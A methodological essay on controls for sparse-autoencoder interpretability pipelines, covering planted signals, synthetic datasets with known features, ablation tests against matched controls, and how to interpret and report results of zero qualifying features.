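The detection limit is about 10 decibels above the background. The top row is a negative control because the pipeline has labels there but no signal. The curve levels off below 100%, so something other than loudness must cause the last few misses. For example, the SAE might split some calls between two units, neither of which passes the rule alone.

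The most useful loudness levels are those where the pipeline starts to fail, here between −5 and +10 decibels. *Scaling K2. II. Assembly of a Fully Automated C5 Planet Candidate Catalog* (2020) recommends placing as many planted signals as possible near the detection threshold for this reason. It also warns that its own measurements are slightly biased, because the planted signals had to meet one of the detection criteria in advance.

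If a planted signal overlaps a real one, the pipeline may be credited with finding the planted signal when it found the real one. *The Occurrence Rate of Planets Around Subgiant Stars from TESS Photometric Survey* (2026) masked the dips of known planets before adding new ones. *Occurrence Rates of Exosatellites Orbiting 3-30MJup Hosts from 44 Spitzer Light Curves* (2024) turned the measurements upside down, so that real dips became bumps, and then planted 426 dips. The flipped data also served as a negative control, so the positive and negative controls had the same noise.

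### What the detection limit depends on

A researcher can also skip the sound and plant the signal directly in the activations. If x is an activation vector and v a direction of length 1, the altered vector is

x′ = x + s · v

where s sets the strength. This is much cheaper, but it assumes that the network would have represented the call as a direction in the first place. It tests the SAE and the qualifying rule, and leaves out anything the network itself loses. Astronomers face the same choice. In *Scaling K2. IV. A Uniform Planet Sample for Campaigns 1-8 and 10-18* (2021), they planted their signals before the software cleaned the data, because signals added afterwards would not show what the cleaning removes.

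A signal planted along an isotropic random direction is probably too easy to detect, because there is little background variation to hide it. Drawing the direction v from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations, as Neeraj and Sarkar did for their controls, gives a harder and more realistic test.

The detection rate can depend more on the definition of "recovered" than on the data. *Sensitivity to Sub-Io-sized Exosatellite Transits in the MIRI LRS Lightcurve* (2025) reports a test with 1,800 planted dips. For bodies a little over a quarter of the Earth's radius, the detection rate ranged from 20% to 50% depending on the measure. One measure required the software to find the right time to within three minutes, and another required statistically strong evidence for a dip. For an audio pipeline, the equivalent choice is whether a qualifying feature only has to respond to the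 planted call or must also stay silent elsewhere.

An average recovery rate can hide large differences between recordings. A pipeline that recovers 80% of planted calls overall might recover nearly all of them in still air and hardly any in wind. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) describes two sets of tests. One used a single planted signal per star and could only measure average performance. The other used thousands of signals on each of a few stars, which helped to separate well-behaved stars from badly behaved ones.

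Some experiments need separate positive controls for different stages. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can report changes that researchers make to their activations. A model might fail to report a change because it lacks the ability, because the change left no usable trace, or because the scoring misses correct reports. The researchers therefore use a simple classifier to check for a trace in the activations, and they check the scoring by running a model trained to report such changes through the entire pipeline.

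### Can SAEs recover features that are known to exist?

Planted signals test a pipeline on a few known features among many unknown ones, but in a fully artificial dataset researchers know every feature. Korznikov and colleagues built such a dataset alongside their tests of frozen random dictionaries. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these directions, multiplied by random strengths. They trained four SAE designs on this data (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka). Each SAE had 3,200 units with about 20 active at a time, the same numbers as in the data.

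For each true direction f, they measured recovery as its cosine similarity with the closest of the SAE's decoder directions dⱼ:

recovery(f) = maxⱼ (f · dⱼ) / (‖f‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

A value of 1 is a perfect match. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest would typically score about 0.35.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a match above 0.8.

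In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one example in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features. The other three recovered 7% to 9%, and nearly all of those were among the most common.

These uneven frequencies help explain how reconstruction can be good when recovery is poor. By Korznikov and colleagues' formula for drawing the frequencies, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity. An SAE can therefore miss nine features in ten and still have the directions that matter most for reconstruction. This doesn't explain the results with equal frequencies, where the three designs must have rebuilt the activations from directions that weren't the true ones.

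TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the features were recoverable. Without it, we couldn't rule out that the other three failed because no method could separate 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. No method had comparable success with unequal frequencies, so some of the rare features in that version may be impossible for any method to recover with that amount of data.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a more extreme case of the same kind. In 200 training runs on artificial data, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features. The median best match was between 0.5 and 0.7, below the required 0.95. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also argues on theoretical grounds that SAEs generally can't recover all features unless those features are extremely sparse.

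*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that a recovery rate holds only for the kind of data that produced it. The features in the test by Korznikov and colleagues occurred independently, whereas real concepts tend to occur in related groups. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real language-model activations, where its frozen versions again scored close to the fully trained one. The 7% to 9% recovery rate shows that a researcher can't infer recovery from explained variance, but for these reasons it is not an estimate of how many real features SAEs find in language models.

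### A more realistic artificial dataset

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added some of the missing structure. Their dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features occur only when a broader one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and some tend to occur together. They trained SAEs with 4,096 units, since SAEs for language models probably also have fewer units than the model has features.

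Each SAE unit served as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matched best. The best SAE design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained the information in a simple form, but the SAEs failed to separate some of it.

The F1 of 0.88 is an average over SAE units, so a feature that no unit matches doesn't lower it. A high F1 therefore doesn't show high sensitivity. With 4,096 units for 16,384 features, at most a quarter of the features can have a unit of their own.

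The Matching Pursuit design explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its explained variance went up and its recovery went down. It was using the overlap to rebuild the activations without finding the features. A researcher who chose between designs by explained variance would have picked this one.

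Artificial data can also provide a positive control for a benchmark's scores. Chanin built a perfect SAE for this dataset, with 4,096 of the true directions and the correct activations, and ran it through an artificial version of the benchmark that tests whether switching units off removes an unwanted association. Eleven of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. A benchmark that scores a perfect SAE below imperfect ones can't measure how close an SAE is to perfect, even if it gives random dictionaries low scores.

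### A matching direction is not a working detector

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) used an artificial network small enough to explain individual failures. The network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. A good SAE had a matching direction for all 22, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. For two of them, the similarity was above 0.999, yet the matching unit was never active in 500 examples that contained the feature.

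In both cases, the network had stored two features in exactly opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one unit for both. An SAE unit can only be zero or positive, so this one responded to one feature and never to its opposite. Bal's matching rule ignored the sign, so it counted the unit as a match for both features. The formula that Korznikov and colleagues used keeps the sign and would not have counted these two cases as matches.

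Bal also tested a deliberately bad SAE. In the first run, the matched unit never responded for 17 of the 22 features. The paper's abstract gives this as 77% of the features that passed the 0.90 bar, but it is 77% of all 22 matches, and Bal mentions only one of the 17 as having passed. After Bal made the training exactly repeatable and ran it again, 3 of the 18 features that passed the bar had a unit that never responded. This is the better estimate, though it too comes from a single small SAE. In a published SAE for GPT-2, 7 of 83 concepts had a matching direction, and one of the 7 units never responded.

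Two tests of what the silent units in the good SAE do also gave contradictory results. Switching such a unit off had no effect on the network's output, because it was already off. Forcing it to a negative value strongly and specifically increased the feature. This shows that the unit's direction affects the network's output, but the unit still isn't a detector, because it can never take a negative value by itself.

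### Does an enriched feature affect its concept?

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* contains the fullest test of whether accepted SAE features do what their names suggest. The researchers trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, for a total of four configurations. Each SAE had 6,144 or 8,192 units, with 32 active at a time. They used 60% of 1,200 sequences of Wikipedia text to train the SAEs, 20% to choose a concept for each feature and 20% to test that feature's effect.

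A concept here was simply a next token. For each feature, the researchers looked for the token t that most often followed when the feature was active, compared with how often it occurred in general:

enrichment = P(next token is t | feature active) / P(next token is t)

A feature qualified if its enrichment was above 4. The token had to occur at least 60 times, because an earlier version without this requirement had favoured tokens too rare to test.

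Each configuration included four null features, tested with the same rule: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates shuffled, the same feature's direction with added noise, and a unit that was almost never active. All 16 failed, and none had an enrichment above 1.2.

These nulls were easy to reject, as the researchers acknowledge. The noisy version still pointed mostly the same way as the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.86, but its enrichment fell from well over 100 to about 1, probably because of how they measured it. By Bayes' rule, enrichment can't exceed 1 divided by the share of positions at which a feature is active. An SAE unit is active at very few positions, but the researchers counted the noisy direction as active wherever the activations pointed even slightly its way. If the noisy direction was active at a quarter of positions or more, it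 could not have passed, whatever it represented. In an earlier run with a different definition of the concept, one noisy version did pass, with an enrichment of 69. A harder test would have given each null a threshold that made it as rarely active as a real unit.

Next came the test of effect. The researchers took the 150 most enriched features in each configuration and subtracted each one's contribution from the activations, which is called ablation. They measured how much the model's prediction loss rose where the next token was the concept (ΔL_C) and where it was something else (ΔL_¬C). The score for a feature f was

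S_f = (ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C) / SE[ΔL_C − ΔL_¬C]

where SE is the standard error of the difference. The test supported a feature if S_f was above 1.96 and ΔL_C was above zero, meaning that removing it hurt predictions of its own concept clearly more than other predictions.

Removing any active feature might do some damage, so the researchers matched each feature with three controls, which were other features from the same layer that were active about as often and as strongly but had a different concept. They removed each control and tested the effect on the original feature's concept. The controls counted as a success for that feature and concept only if at least two of the three passed.

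Of the 600 features, 191 had a concept that was too rare in the last part of the text, and 4 had no suitable control. Ablation supported 45% of the remaining 405 features and 0.5% of the controls. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points.

The majority rule slightly understates how often controls pass, because a pass by chance in one of three doesn't count. With only one control per feature, 2% of controls passed, so the contrast with the real features remains large. High enrichment is therefore evidence that a feature affects its concept. But more than half of the features that passed the enrichment test failed the ablation test, and raising the enrichment threshold would not have helped much. Among the ten most enriched features in each configuration, ablation supported 55%.

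### What the researchers changed after the first result

The researchers fixed their main comparison in writing on 1 September 2026, before the first run with matched controls, and committed to withdrawing the claim if the confidence interval included zero. In that run, ablation supported 46% of features and 7% of controls. They then made seven changes, which they list:

- They split the text into three parts, so that they no longer chose and tested a concept on the same data.
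- They defined the concept as the next token instead of the current one.
- They subtracted only the feature's own contribution, where they had previously erased its whole direction.
- They calculated the standard error from sequences instead of tokens.
- They used three controls instead of one and matched them on strength as well as frequency.
- They changed how they calculated the confidence interval.
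- They left out features whose concept was too rare to test, as their written plan required.

Most of these changes make the test fairer. They are unlikely to have created the effect, because the difference between features and controls was already 39 percentage points before any of them, but they do affect its size. If the untestable features count as failures, ablation supports 31% instead of 45%. Most of the untestable features shared a single concept, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in one article and never in the part of the text used for the final test.

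### How far to trust the ablation test

The researchers ran a positive control to check whether the ablation test would miss real effects. For each concept, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most alter the model's score for the concept's token, and removed that direction instead of the feature. This should hurt predictions of the concept more than other predictions. They accepted the control in a configuration if it hurt the other predictions more in fewer than 10% of cases.

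| Configuration | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Positive control detected | Positive control had the opposite effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The positive control was valid only for the smaller model, where the test detected 90% of the known directions and supported 40% of the enriched features. In layer 8 of the larger model, the test supported features six times as often as it detected the control. The test could clearly find effects in that layer, so the control was faulty, and the test's sensitivity in the larger model is unknown.

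Even the 90% probably overstates the test's sensitivity to ordinary features. The researchers kept the two configurations in which the control worked, and they judged whether it worked by the same score they used to measure detection. The control was also a direction chosen for its strong influence on the concept, which makes it easier to detect. Removing it at several reduced strengths would show how weak an effect the test can detect.

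*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) describes a stricter response to a failed positive control. In one part of the study, the threshold for detecting a change was about three times the size of the effect, and the positive control did not stand out either. The researchers declared that part uninformative and drew no conclusion from it.

Ablation can also miss what a feature does, and a better positive control would not reveal this. Removing one of several features that carry the same information may change nothing, as in the toy network of Méloux and colleagues. The 118 features that all pointed to "Townsend" suggest that SAEs can produce many such duplicates.

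The researchers therefore also switched features on where they were normally inactive and checked whether the model got better at predicting the concept. This test supported 65% of the 405 features, including 100 of the 222 that ablation had not supported. At least one of the two interventions supported 70% of the features.

The higher figure needs some caution because the researchers had not planned this test in advance and ran no matched controls, so it isn't clear how often switching on an unrelated feature would have passed. Forcing a feature on can also produce an effect that the network never produces by itself, as with Bal's negative values. Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature in ordinary text, while activation tests whether the feature can influence the output at all. A feature may pass one test and fail the other, and the 30% that failed both may still affect something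 other than the next token that the researchers chose as their concept.

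## What zero qualifying features means

Most of the controls so far start with labelled data and break something in it. A researcher can also run the pipeline on data that has plenty of structure but never had labels, such as a month of forest recordings that nobody has listened to. No feature can match a label that doesn't exist, so the pipeline should report no qualifying features.

When a negative control yields zero qualifying features, the researcher learns something about the pipeline. A zero on real, labelled data can mean that there was nothing to find, but it also has other possible causes.

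### Why structure is a harder control than noise

White noise has no recurring patterns, so a person would struggle to name most of the features an SAE learns from it. In a forest, rain arrives in bursts, insects chirp at a steady rate and a bird repeats the same phrase. Each of these sounds can produce a strong, tidy feature that is easy to name. If a rule in practice selects features for being strong at a few distinct moments, testing it on forest recordings might expose that fault, but testing it on white noise probably won't.

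*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* illustrates the difference with a small experiment. The researchers hid a wave, 0.4 sin 3x, in some data and had a model propose terms that might explain it. In each of three runs, their filter accepted between two and five of eight proposals. When they replaced the wave with pure noise, the filter accepted none of the eight in any run. However, the model never proposed sin 3x. It proposed related waves such as sin πx, so every accepted term was a near miss. The noise control could not have revealed this, because noise contains no wave to nearly match.

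### Placeholder labels

The qualifying rule in the audio example compares a feature's strength inside and outside labelled windows, so it can't run without windows. The researcher therefore supplies placeholders:

1. Fix the pipeline and the qualifying rule.
2. Before anyone listens to the recordings or looks at the activations, have a random number generator place 200 two-second windows, as bunched together as the real labels are.
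3. Run the whole pipeline as if the placeholders were labels, and count the qualifying features.
4. Repeat with new placeholders.

Windows placed at moments that sound interesting, rather than at random, are effectively real labels, so features should match them. Windows made by clustering the activations are equally bad controls, because the clusters and the features both come from the activations.

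Even evenly spaced windows can give a misleading result. Suppose insects sing for 10 seconds in every 30. Windows at exact 30-second intervals all fall at the same point in this cycle, and the insects have about a one-in-three chance of singing at that point. If they are, a feature for the insects would be strong in every window and weak most of the rest of the time. With random placement, about a third of the windows contain singing, the same share as in the whole recording.

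*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) used a similar control on speech. The study named SAE features from a text-to-speech model and accepted a name only if it passed three thresholds. In one control, the researchers replaced each clip with a random utterance, which still had a voice, words and pauses but no connection to the feature.

One threshold required at least three correct answers in five trials, where a guess has a 1 in 11 chance of being right. Guessing meets this threshold about 0.65% of the time, so about 23 of the 3,583 features eligible for naming would pass it by chance. A control on all the features could return zero only if the other two thresholds removed those 23.

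### What a zero on unlabelled data shows

If many runs with placeholders return no qualifying features, then structure alone rarely triggers the rule. As with any control, the number of runs limits how rare we can say this is. The result applies only to the kind of structure in those recordings, so if the pipeline is meant for forests, the forest archive is a better choice than recordings of a quiet office.

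The recordings may contain meaningful features even if none qualify. Stevens and colleagues trained SAEs on an image network's activations without labels for body parts. When they later compared the features with labelled photographs of fish, they found features for the head, the dorsal fin and the eye. If they had used randomly placed patches instead of the real labels, no feature should have qualified, but the SAEs would still have contained the fin feature.

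A zero can also come from a rule that never ran. With no labels and no placeholders, a feature's recall is 0/0, because there are no labelled samples to detect. Some software replaces this undefined value with 0 without warning, so every feature fails on every dataset and the result is uninformative. The researcher can catch this by checking whether the 4,096 scores are all blank or identical. If the rule had run, they would fall short of the threshold by varying amounts.

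*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports such a case, an attempt to use a chemistry model as a control for a test on language models. The test compares two models' next-token predictions, and the chemistry model shares no vocabulary with an English one. The paper describes the result as undefined, not as a rejection, and replaces the control with others on which the test could be run.

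### Telling the causes apart

When the labels are real and the pipeline still reports nothing, the researcher has at least five explanations to consider.

| Cause | Example in the recordings | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing there | The network has no feature for animal calls | No direct check; this explanation gains support as the others fail |
| Low sensitivity | Most calls are too faint | Plant calls of known loudness and count how many the pipeline finds |
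| A rule that no feature can pass | Too few scrambles for the threshold | Give the rule a perfect artificial feature |
| Wrong layer or wrong labels | The label times are ten seconds late | Train a classifier on all the activations of each layer, and listen to a sample of the labels |
| Software fault | The code loads activations from the wrong recording | Run a case with a certain answer |

The easiest way to check a result of zero is to add a perfect feature to the 4,096 candidates, one that equals 1 during every labelled call and 0 elsewhere. If this feature doesn't qualify, no real feature could have. Working through the rule by hand then shows whether it is impossible to meet or the code applies it wrongly.

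In a test on protein models, the same researchers compared a network layer with itself, a comparison that can fail only if the code is broken. They also required a description that keeps all the information about a system to score exactly 1. This way they found three faulty versions of one of their tests, none of which had given an obviously wrong number.

A rule can also exclude real effects by design. One of their tests looks for a missing quantity, such as charge carried away by an unseen particle, and reports it only if it exceeds 6% of the total. When they hid 2.5% or 5%, the imbalance was 16 or 31 times the measurement uncertainty, respectively, but the test still reported nothing. More data would not change this, because the effect is too small for the rule. In the audio example, a feature with a difference of 0.8 between calls and other sounds would fail a rule that requires 1, even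 if its p-value were tiny.

The classifier in the fourth row is trained on all the activations at once, using the labels, so it doesn't depend on the SAE. If it predicts calls well in recordings it wasn't trained on, then both the labels and the layer carry information, and that information must be lost in the SAE or the rule. If the classifier succeeds only at another layer, the researcher searched the wrong one. If it fails at every layer, that suggests a problem with the labels or the network. Sliding the labels a few seconds each way would reveal the timing error listed in the table.

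Such checks can narrow down the explanations for a zero. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports a search of 129 chaotic systems that found no acceptable simplified description for any of them. The rule for accepting a description could be met, because it had accepted all 24 correct descriptions on systems with known answers. To check whether the search was discarding too much by keeping only half of each system's directions, the researchers repeated it, dropping a single direction each time, and again none passed.

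They concluded that the search was the wrong tool. It can propose only flat (linear) descriptions, and these systems move along curved surfaces, so the zero is not evidence that chaotic systems lack simpler descriptions. The rule is also strict. On the systems with known answers, tilting a correct description by 0.03 to 0.08 radians (about 2 to 5 degrees) was enough to make it fail, so a search that came close would often have returned zero too.

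### How likely is a zero when features exist?

Suppose the data contain k real features, and the pipeline finds each with probability q, independently of the others. The probability that it finds none is

P(zero) = (1 − q)^k

If a pipeline has a probability q = 0.1 of finding each feature, and detections are independent, it will miss all k = 10 features in about 35% of studies.

A researcher who initially thought ten features and none were equally likely should still give ten features a probability of 0.35/(0.35 + 1), or 26%, after a result of zero. If q were 0.5, that probability would be about 0.1%. Both figures assume that the pipeline never reports false features.

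The photographs that Stevens and colleagues used provide some realistic values of q. For each of four methods, q in the table is the share of the 150 kinds of object that the method covered. The table shows how often a search for ten such objects would find nothing at each value of q.

| Method | Objects covered | P(zero) for ten objects | Objects needed for P(zero) below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | 2.6% | 0.77 | 114 |
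| Principal component analysis | 7.9% | 0.44 | 37 |
| Standard SAE | 41.7% | 0.005 | 6 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 45.0% | 0.003 | 6 |

A result of zero depends on the method as much as on the network, which is the same in every row. A researcher who used k-means, which sorts activations into groups around typical examples, would probably find none of the ten objects. With either SAE, a zero would be strong evidence that something was different about those ten.

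The formula gives too low a probability when features tend to be missed together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the researcher picked the wrong layer, where q is 0, and otherwise q is 0.2. The average q is still 0.1, but the probability of missing all ten features is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^10, or 0.55 instead of 0.35. A wrong layer, bad labels or a software fault affects every feature at once, so having more real features in the data doesn't protect against them.

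Finding zero qualifying features in a few settings may also mean that the rate is low rather than zero. When Li matched features between SAEs, no weakly matched pair passed the test in the three main settings. In the setting used to develop the method, 3 of 1,259 did.

### No genuine reasoning features

Several groups have reported SAE features for reasoning in language models, typically by looking for features that activate more strongly on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested such features by trying to show that each one was not a reasoning feature.

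The main experiments covered 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, the researchers took the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with each feature, such as three single tokens, into 64-token passages of web text. They excluded a feature if this raised its activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations and the rise was statistically significant. This excluded between 45% and 90% of the features.

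In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted words reproduced the strongest responses to real reasoning text better than the typical ones. They raised average activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 for reasoning text, but raised the median only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 for reasoning text.

Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of the remaining features in each combination to another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini wrote text without reasoning that should activate it, and rewrote reasoning passages so that they kept their meaning but should not activate it. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if activation rose above half the feature's maximum on reasoning text, and a rewritten passage counted if activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts of each kind per round and gave its verdict after ten rounds, or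 earlier if it had three counterexamples of each kind.

It judged none of the 248 features to be genuine reasoning features and was highly confident about 236 of them. Many of the features responded to openers such as "Let's break down". Eight further runs, on three more models and with two other ways of ranking features, added 126 verdicts, all negative.

The test may be so strict that almost no feature could pass. Ma and colleagues call their definition "intentionally strict". It requires a feature to ignore text that merely sounds like reasoning and to stay active however real reasoning is worded. Gemini could also see how the feature responded and try again. A feature that tracks reasoning correctly in 99% of ordinary text might still fail if Gemini found three exceptions in 50 attempts. Finding zero qualifying features is therefore good evidence that none of these features responds only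 to reasoning, but much weaker evidence that they carry no information about it.

A positive control would help show how strict the procedure is. Gemini could attack features whose meaning few people dispute, such as one for French text. If those failed too, the zero would reflect the procedure more than the reasoning features. The main experiments don't include this control, so the procedure's sensitivity is unknown and there is no value of q to put in the formula for P(zero).

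The zero also covers fewer features than it may seem to. In the main experiments, 364 features remained after the insertion test, and Gemini examined 248 of them. If those 248 were an independent sample, up to 1.2% of features like them could be genuine. All of them came from the top 100 in SAEs with at least 16,384 features.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why an SAE might have no reasoning feature even if the network represents reasoning. Suppose the activation on a reasoning passage is

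h = a·v + b·g

where v is the direction for a recurring cue such as the word "wait", and g is the rest of the reasoning, spread evenly and at random over n other directions. If the SAE's sparsity penalty is λ, the expected share of g's energy (its squared length) that survives is at most

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

With λ at half of b, this limit is 74% for 10 directions and 1.4% for 100. A cue of the same total strength keeps 56% of its energy because it lies in one direction, so the penalty applies only once. The SAE therefore keeps "wait" and discards most of the rest.

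The calculation assumes ideal directions and ignores how SAEs train, so it only shows that such a loss is possible. It fits the pattern of the results, and Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. A classifier trained on all the activations would test this possibility better than any search for single features.

### A zero from a wiring fault

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) trained SAEs with 8,192 features each at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, a network that forecasts series of numbers such as temperatures or sales. Mishra then ran the network on artificial series with known properties, such as a rising trend, a seasonal cycle or a sudden jump, and labelled each feature whose activation correlated strongly enough with one of these properties.

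The first version of the labelling code loaded the activations incorrectly and labelled 0% of the features. After Mishra fixed the loading, it labelled 15.3%. A later version, which accounted for the direction of trends and jumps, labelled 17.2%, or 8,462 of 49,152.

Finding zero qualifying features is hard to believe when the data are artificial series with obvious trends and cycles, so the result suggests a fault in the analysis. The same fault could have been mistaken for a discovery about the network if the data had been recordings that nobody had studied before.

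An exact zero can be suspicious even without known answers, because a lenient search should pass some unrelated features by chance. The lenient rule in the audio example should pass about 41. If it passes none with the real labels and none in any scrambled run, something is probably broken.

Mishra calls the labels heuristic and reports no run with scrambled properties, so some of them may be chance matches. The 15.3% therefore does not measure how many labels are right.

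The labelled share also depended heavily on the layer. In the final version, it was 59.8% at the end of the encoder, which processes the input, and 3.1% in the middle of the decoder, which produces the forecast. The end of the encoder had 1,439 features for seasonal cycles, while an early encoder layer had 12. Someone who searched only that early layer with a slightly stricter rule could have reported that Chronos has no features for seasonal cycles.

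A layer can also be important when few of its features have labels. Removing 64 features from the middle of the encoder, where 25.8% of features had labels, raised the forecast error from 2.61 to 25.32. Removing 64 from the end of the encoder lowered it from 3.62 to 2.73.

Faulty inputs, like faulty code, can produce a result of zero. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off 50 SAE features in each of Geneformer and scGPT, the two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. A feature passed the test if switching it off affected the genes linked to it at least twice as much as other genes. Thirty of the 50 features passed in Geneformer, and none passed in scGPT. But the scGPT run had used an activity level of 1.0 for every gene, because the original values had not been saved. Kendiukhov names this as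 the likely reason for the weak result and does not conclude that scGPT's features lack specific effects.

### Half the features annotated, few regulators found

The main negative result in the same study is close to zero, but not zero. Kendiukhov collected 82,525 features from the 18 layers of Geneformer, and 52.4% of them matched at least one term in five biological databases. These matches show that features group genes that belong together, but not whether the network represents which genes control which others.

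To test that, Kendiukhov used cells in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time. Of the 100 genes tested, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. At least one feature in layer 11 changed for 92 of the 100 genes. But the changed features matched the genes that the factor is known to control for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors, or 6.2%. Kendiukhov had set a target of 30%.

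The 92 detections make a complete breakdown unlikely, since the pipeline clearly detected a change in the cells. Another possible cause was the SAE's training data, which came from a single line of cancer cells. Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of those cells and immune, kidney and lung cells. The count rose to 5 of 48 in layer 11, and was 4 in layer 5, 1 in layer 17 and 0 in layer 0.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer itself. The second run makes the training data a less likely cause, but other causes remain possible. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the database of known targets contains only a fraction of the real ones. Each gene had only 20 altered cells, and an average of 2.54 features responded, which leaves little to compare with a list of targets. No positive control measured how often the test would succeed if the network did represent regulation.

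Without one, the count can't separate the two explanations. Leaving false positives aside, the expected number of passes is

48 × (share of factors that the network represents) × (sensitivity of the test)

Three passes out of 48 factors could mean that the network represents only three of them and the test is perfect. The result would fit equally well if the network represented all 48 and the test detected 6% of them.

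The true count may be below three. The three factors that passed the first time all failed with the new SAEs, and five others passed instead. If the test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, an average of 2.4 of the 48 factors would pass by chance. Kendiukhov calls the pattern of gains and losses stochastic. Scrambling which targets belong to which factor and rerunning the comparison would show how many passes to expect by chance.

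### When both conditions perform badly

Researchers often report a result of zero as a difference between two conditions, such as real labels scoring no better than scrambled ones. Zare (2026) warns in *Cross-Cohort Spectral—Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* that this difference means little if both conditions fail.

Zare tested whether the activations of five EEG networks contain information about slow fluctuations in the alpha rhythm, in which the rhythm's strength at one moment is related to its strength many seconds later. This relationship depends on the order of events. In one control, Zare trained a small network to predict the size of the effect from each person's activations in their true order, then did the same with the order shuffled. If the activations contain usable information about order, the predictions should be more accurate with the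 true order.

The score was R², which is 0 for always guessing the average and negative for predictions worse than that. Suppose the true order scores −0.15 and the shuffled order −0.14. The gap is about zero, but neither network learned to predict anything, so the comparison gives no information about order. Zare writes that a null gap "is not evidence of absence" when both conditions do worse than guessing the average.

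Even where a network had learned something, the gap was unstable. For BIOT, it was −0.004 with batches of 128 examples and 0.036 with batches of 32, so whether the order seemed to matter depended partly on a training setting unrelated to the brain.

In the study's main analysis, BIOT's activations predicted the effect with an R² of 0.232 in a Korean dataset of 764 recordings. In a Latin American dataset of 79 recordings, all five networks had negative scores. The activations of BIOT and another network, CBraMod, predicted a simpler property of the signal well in both datasets, with R² between 0.459 and 0.757, so the small dataset was still usable. Zare therefore concludes that these methods could not reliably extract the slow fluctuations, and leaves open whether another method could.

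*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes a clearer case of the same problem. The researchers audited SHAPE, a method in which a language model reads another model's written reasoning and marks where the reasoning starts a new line of thought or returns to an old one. They tested SHAPE on scrambled reasoning, which should look different from the original, and on a positive control made by joining two separate solutions to one problem. The original method uses a model with 27 billion weights, but their hardware could run only one with 7 billion.

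The smaller model marked no returns in 120 pieces of reasoning. The measure that should separate scrambled reasoning from the original scored between 0.52 and 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. The positive control scored 0.39, so the smaller model couldn't do the task. The researchers therefore called the audit inconclusive and did not take the scores near 0.5 as evidence that SHAPE can't tell scrambled reasoning from the original.

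### Reporting a zero

A reader can judge a zero only if the report gives enough detail to rule out the dull explanations. It should state:

- the network, the layers and the number of candidate features, including any that an earlier step removed
- the exact qualifying rule, when the researcher fixed it, and the best score that any candidate reached
- the number of labels and how many independent recordings, people or animals they came from
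- how many features would pass by chance, and whether a perfect feature could pass
- the pipeline's sensitivity to planted features, with the conditions under which it was measured
- any faults that the researcher found and repaired, and the counts before and after

The conclusion should then claim no more than these facts support. In the audio example, a good report might read: "None of 4,096 features from layer 6 qualified for the 200 labelled calls in 40 recordings. The rule required a difference of 1 between calls and equally loud windows, and the best feature reached 0.7. An artificial perfect feature passed. The pipeline found 96% of planted calls at 10 decibels above the background, but only 38% at the background level and 6% at 5 decibels below it. The result is therefore good evidence against a feature in that layer that responds to loud calls as strongly as the rule requires, but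 almost no evidence about calls fainter than the background."
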